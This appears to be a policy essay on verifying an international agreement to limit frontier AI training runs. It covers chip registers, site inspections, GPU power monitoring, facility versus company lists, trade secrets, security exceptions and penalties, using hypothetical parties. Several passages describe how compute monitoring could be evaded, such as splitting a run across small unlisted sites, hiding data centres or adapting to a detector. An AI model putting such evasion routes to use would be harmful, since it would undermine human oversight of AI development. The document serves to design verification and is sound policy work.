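Employees are the most likely source of evidence about a secret training run. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors, as the Scher draft notes, and it would be hard to hide a breach from so many people. The draft forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations. It also cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them and promises them asylum. But few people would take the risk in a country whose government wanted the run kept secret. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a run.

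Chip records can show who has enough computing power for a large training run. Under the draft, governments would register the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above a small size, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Much of this information is already available. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for just 15% of the chips, but it was looking only for large sites. Governments could locate more by using customs and sales records, though a register cannot show what a chip is computing.

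Inspectors can check that part while they are on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers site inspections feasible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors look for tampered-with chips and compare their findings with the data centre's usage reports.

The Scher draft allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, on 24 hours' notice. But its executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, must approve each one by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no state is known to have requested such an inspection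 since the convention took effect in 1997, probably because the request is an open accusation. An AI agreement should also have its staff choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply that anyone had cheated.

### Checking a data centre between visits

Researchers are developing ways to monitor chips when no inspector is present. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that one Nvidia chip drew and compared it with recordings of the work its operator had declared. The method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among other work, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

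That is a promising result, but a large data centre would be much harder to monitor. If separate monitors on 10,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips. The method also depends on honest initial recordings, and Kimpson did not test it against an operator who adapted to the detector.

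*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole site through its connection to the outside world. The verifier would store a timestamped code for all the data going in and out. If a question arose later, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic.

Neither method works at a site that inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that most of the proposed measures apply to known sites, although verification is most likely to fail at finding hidden ones. Investigators can probably find a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100 chips if its owner has not tried to hide it, but smaller sites are much harder to find.

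Arvania's threshold in the specimen schedule is 10^25 operations, which 10,000 H100s could reach in about 12 days at the speed the Scher draft assumes. A run above the threshold could therefore take place at a site that inspectors had missed, so the agreement should not promise to detect every such run.

### Listing companies or listing buildings

Nuclear and chemical agreements mostly list places. Under an agreement that took effect in 1980, the United States gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of civilian nuclear sites, including privately owned power stations, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The government leaves out sites with direct national security significance and can take others off the list. The agency has inspected only a few of the listed sites. Inspections there can reveal little about whether the United States is building nuclear weapons, since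 the country already has them. The American offer to accept inspections mainly reassured countries such as West Germany and Japan that American companies would face them too.

Governments that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention declare private plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities. They must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention's inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic. In the United States, a 1998 law requires companies to admit the inspectors, and officials can seek a search warrant if a company refuses. A plant stays on the list when a new owner buys it. A similar rule would be useful in the AI industry, where developers merge and rent one another's computers.

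The two kinds of list would work differently for a large run. Suppose Osprey performs 2 × 10^25 operations, split equally across five data centres.

| Situation | List of companies | List of facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Arvania has declared all five sites | Osprey must report the total | Inspectors see five jobs of 4 × 10^24, all below the threshold, unless they combine the records |
| One site is in a country outside the agreement | Osprey must still report the total, but inspectors cannot enter that site | Inspectors can see only four-fifths of the run |
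| All five sites are secret | Osprey is in breach, but nobody knows where to look | Misses the run |
| A company that nobody has listed does the training | Misses it until a government adds the company | Site records can reveal the customer |

Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer could spread a run over sites too small to be on a facility list, including the one in the Scher draft. Under a company list, the whole run is a breach wherever the computers are, but inspectors have no address to visit.

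Arvania should therefore have both. An eighth part of its schedule could list every data centre above a certain size. Osprey would get a number for each run it declared, and every site would record which run its chips had worked on. Inspectors could then add up the five jobs and compare the sum with Osprey's own total. Any large job without a number would need an explanation.

### Trade secrets

Under Article XVII of the GPA, a government that receives information from another government about a purchase needs permission to pass on details that would harm competition in later tenders. No party has to disclose confidential information if doing so would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests or the public interest.

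That exemption would be too broad for AI. Tarn's code, data and plans are commercially valuable, so Arvania could withhold almost everything an evaluator needed. The agreement should let evaluators see the information but restrict what they do with it.

The Scher draft has some good rules for protecting developers' secrets. Staff could examine code and data at the training site, a log would record their access, and inspectors could not remove storage devices. However, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each large run, and both governments would receive information about it. Developers in each country could reasonably fear that their methods would reach competitors in the other.

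Evaluators from a third country would be easier to accept. They could tell the other parties only whether Tarn's compute figure was accurate and whether Tarn had met each condition. Tarn could also use the methods the Chemical Weapons Convention allows during a challenge inspection, such as covering equipment unrelated to the inquiry, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. Evaluators who leaked secrets should face prosecution at home, and no evaluator should be free to join a rival developer right after the evaluation.

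### How much a security exception would remove

Article III of the GPA lets a party take any action, or withhold any information, that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when buying arms or making purchases indispensable for national security. This wording leaves much of the decision to the party. Since 2019, WTO panels have held that they can review a similar exception in the agreement on trade in goods, but the United States rejects that view.

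In procurement, a government can exempt fighter jet purchases and still open contracts for office computers. A training run is harder to divide, because the same model can serve both soldiers and office workers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If having a military customer were enough to make a run "indispensable for national security", the exception could have covered the main models of all four companies.

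Suppose Arvania's developers plan six training runs in a year, two of 6 × 10^25 operations and four of 2 × 10^25. The defence ministry wants to use the two largest models. If Arvania exempts those two runs, it exempts only a third of the runs but 60% of the computation, and probably the two most dangerous models.

The specimen schedule avoids this by exempting only training that the armed forces carry out themselves. A government could still move its largest runs into a military laboratory. Under IAEA rules, a state can take nuclear material out of inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity. As a similar limit, Arvania could report the total compute of its exempt runs each year and have security-cleared evaluators apply the same tests. The other parties could not verify the results, but they would know how much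 training the exception covered. If the total grew quickly, they could share less with Arvania.

Governments can also use their own laws to restore a broad exception that a treaty leaves out. The 1998 American law on chemical inspections lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. Parties to an AI agreement should check one another's laws for clauses like this before accepting one another's schedules.

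### Pausing a run and paying for a breach

When other parties suspect a breach, stopping the training run matters more at first than deciding on a penalty. The Scher draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If Arvania had no good answer by then, it could order Tarn to pause, much as a procurement authority can suspend a purchase. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so Tarn could resume later, but if it rented 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it would lose $2.4 million a day. A government that demanded a pause without credible evidence should have to cover that loss.

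If Tarn deceived competent inspectors, Tarn should bear the penalty. To deter a company that cares only about money, a fine has to satisfy

*F* > *G* / *p*,

where *F* is the fine, *G* is what the company gains from the breach and *p* is the chance that someone catches it. If a secret run was worth $1 billion and Tarn had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. A maximum fine of 3% of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, would be that large only for a company with turnover above $133 billion.

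Arvania should therefore take away the benefit as well. It could bar Tarn from selling or using the model until the model passed its tests, or order Tarn to delete it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the facial recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would also let governments sanction the data centre, depending on how far it was to blame. This would give cloud companies a reason to check their customers.

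Arvania should share the penalty if it had no working law, ignored a warning or ordered the run itself. The other parties could then suspend its vote and withdraw benefits such as recognition of its evaluations. A rule like Article XX:3 could keep the dispute from spreading to unrelated trade, as long as it did not protect Arvania's access to chips. The Scher draft goes much further and permits cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort. That threat is consistent with the draft's aim of preventing superintelligence from causing human extinction, but few governments would join an agreement on notice and testing that came with it.

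Arvania should not be penalized for finding a breach itself. If it lost its vote and its supply of chips for reporting Tarn, officials who discovered a secret training run would be tempted to keep quiet. A government that stops the run, tells the other parties within ten days and punishes the developer should keep all its rights. A government that hides the run should lose more than one that failed to notice it.
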